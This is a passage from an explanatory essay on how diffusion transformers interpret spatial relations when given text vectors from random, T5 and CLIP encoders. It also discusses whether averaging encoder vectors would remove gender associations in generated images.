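*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes a similar claim about the fixed template text that accompanies a prompt. Both findings show that the image model has somewhere to store intermediate results, but neither shows that it uses such tokens to determine which box is white.

### How a diffusion transformer reads "above"

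Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar vectors by training a new image model for each encoder. Each of their 10,000 training pictures shows one red shape and one blue shape, with a caption such as "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle". The image models are diffusion transformers that use cross-attention, so the text vectors don't change as the picture develops.

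Besides T5-XXL and CLIP, they used an "encoder" that gives each token a fixed random vector and, in one version, adds a signal for the token's position. These vectors contain no knowledge of language. The table shows how often the largest image models drew the correct relation, first with the wording used in training and then with "the" inserted before the second object.

| Text vectors | Training wording | With "the" added |
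|---|---|---|
| Random, without position | 21% | 21% |
| Random, with position | 84% | 86% |
| T5-XXL | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

Random word vectors with position information did as well as T5 embeddings. A diffusion transformer can therefore learn to interpret simple spatial relations from word identity and order alone, even without joint attention. This result is better evidence of that ability than the averaging experiments, though the test covered only a tiny vocabulary.

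Wang, Fan and Pan also worked out how the image model does this. Each attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. With random vectors, one head reads relation words such as "above" and marks the part of the image where the first object should go. A head in a later layer then reads the shape word and draws the shape in the marked area. Blocking the first head's access to the relation words cut the share of correct relations from 67% to 33%, while blocking other heads had negligible effects.

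With T5, the image model found a shortcut. T5's vector for the second shape word already includes the relation between the objects, so the image model reads it from there. Hiding the relation words had little effect, but hiding the second shape word halved accuracy. The researchers could even move the objects by editing that one vector. For "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they calculated

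$$v' = v_{\text{square}} - r_{\text{lower left}} + 3\,r_{\text{lower right}}$$

where $r$ is the average contribution of a relation to the vector. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

The shortcut made the T5 version fragile. None of the training captions had "the" before an object, and adding it shifted the vector for "square" in a direction that the image model had learned to treat as a relation. But the CLIP version also gets the relation mainly from the second shape word, and adding "the" didn't harm it, so relying on context doesn't necessarily make an image model fragile. If a system were trained on millions of varied captions, those captions would include such small changes.

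*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* cites this study as support for its view that composition happens in the image model, but the study supports that view only for random vectors. With T5 and CLIP, the encoder combined the objects and their relation, and the image model used the result. A more accurate conclusion is that a diffusion transformer can do the composition itself but may not when the encoder has already done it.

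Larger systems may do both. Wang, Fan and Pan tested PixArt-Sigma, a trained diffusion transformer, with the prompt "a dog is on the left of a human". Most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. When averaging removes the context, a system like this could rely on word order instead, which would explain why FLUX.1 lost so little.

If U-Nets do rely more on their encoders, comparisons using U-Nets, such as Imagen's and Nvidia's, may overstate how much a better encoder would improve a diffusion transformer. But the encoder still matters somewhat. In Kuaishou's experiments with a diffusion transformer, for instance, averaging an encoder's layers improved the images.

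### What averaging leaves of an association

None of these experiments counted the men and women in pictures of "a nurse" or "a botanist", so any conclusion about gender associations is an inference. The averaging removes the information a word's vector carries about the rest of its sentence but keeps the word's meaning. If an encoder links "nurse" with women, that link probably belongs mostly to the word itself and would survive the averaging.

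Averaging could even strengthen it. In the caption "a nurse checking her notes", T5's vector for "nurse" can reflect "her". If the averaged captions mention women more often than men, the averaged vector will lean towards women, even though the prompt "a nurse" contains no pronoun. If an LLM encodes all the sentences with the same system prompt, any shift the system prompt causes in every sentence will also remain in the average.

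Kuchlous and colleagues' experiment with balanced images also suggests that associations don't need sentence context. The experiment used word vectors that were the same in every sentence, yet these seem to have skewed the gender of the generated nurses and philosophers. So the finding that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 need little context is evidence of a limit on how much their encoders contribute to composition, but it is almost no evidence of how much they contribute to stereotypes.

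The distilled encoders don't settle the question either. They are trained to make FLUX.1 respond as it does to T5-XXL, so it would probably still draw common professions with the same usual gender. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that compression can introduce or amplify biases but report no measurements. The risk is probably greatest for words missing from the training prompts. A distilled encoder that gives "man" and "cat" the same vector could do the same with two professions, and the image model would then draw the same mix of people for both.

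Averaging would help in studying associations that do come from context. FLUX.1 drew far fewer men for "a beautiful portrait of a surgeon" than for a corporate one. If the difference disappeared with averaged vectors, the cause would probably be how "beautiful" changes the encoder's vector for "surgeon". If it remained, the association must arise in the image model.

Random vectors with positions would be a better control. An image model trained on them with ordinary captioned photographs could not inherit stereotypes from a text encoder's pretraining, so its pictures of nurses would be a baseline for otherwise identical models trained with CLIP, T5 or an LLM. The baseline would be least reliable for rare words such as "farrier", because random vectors don't place similar words close together.
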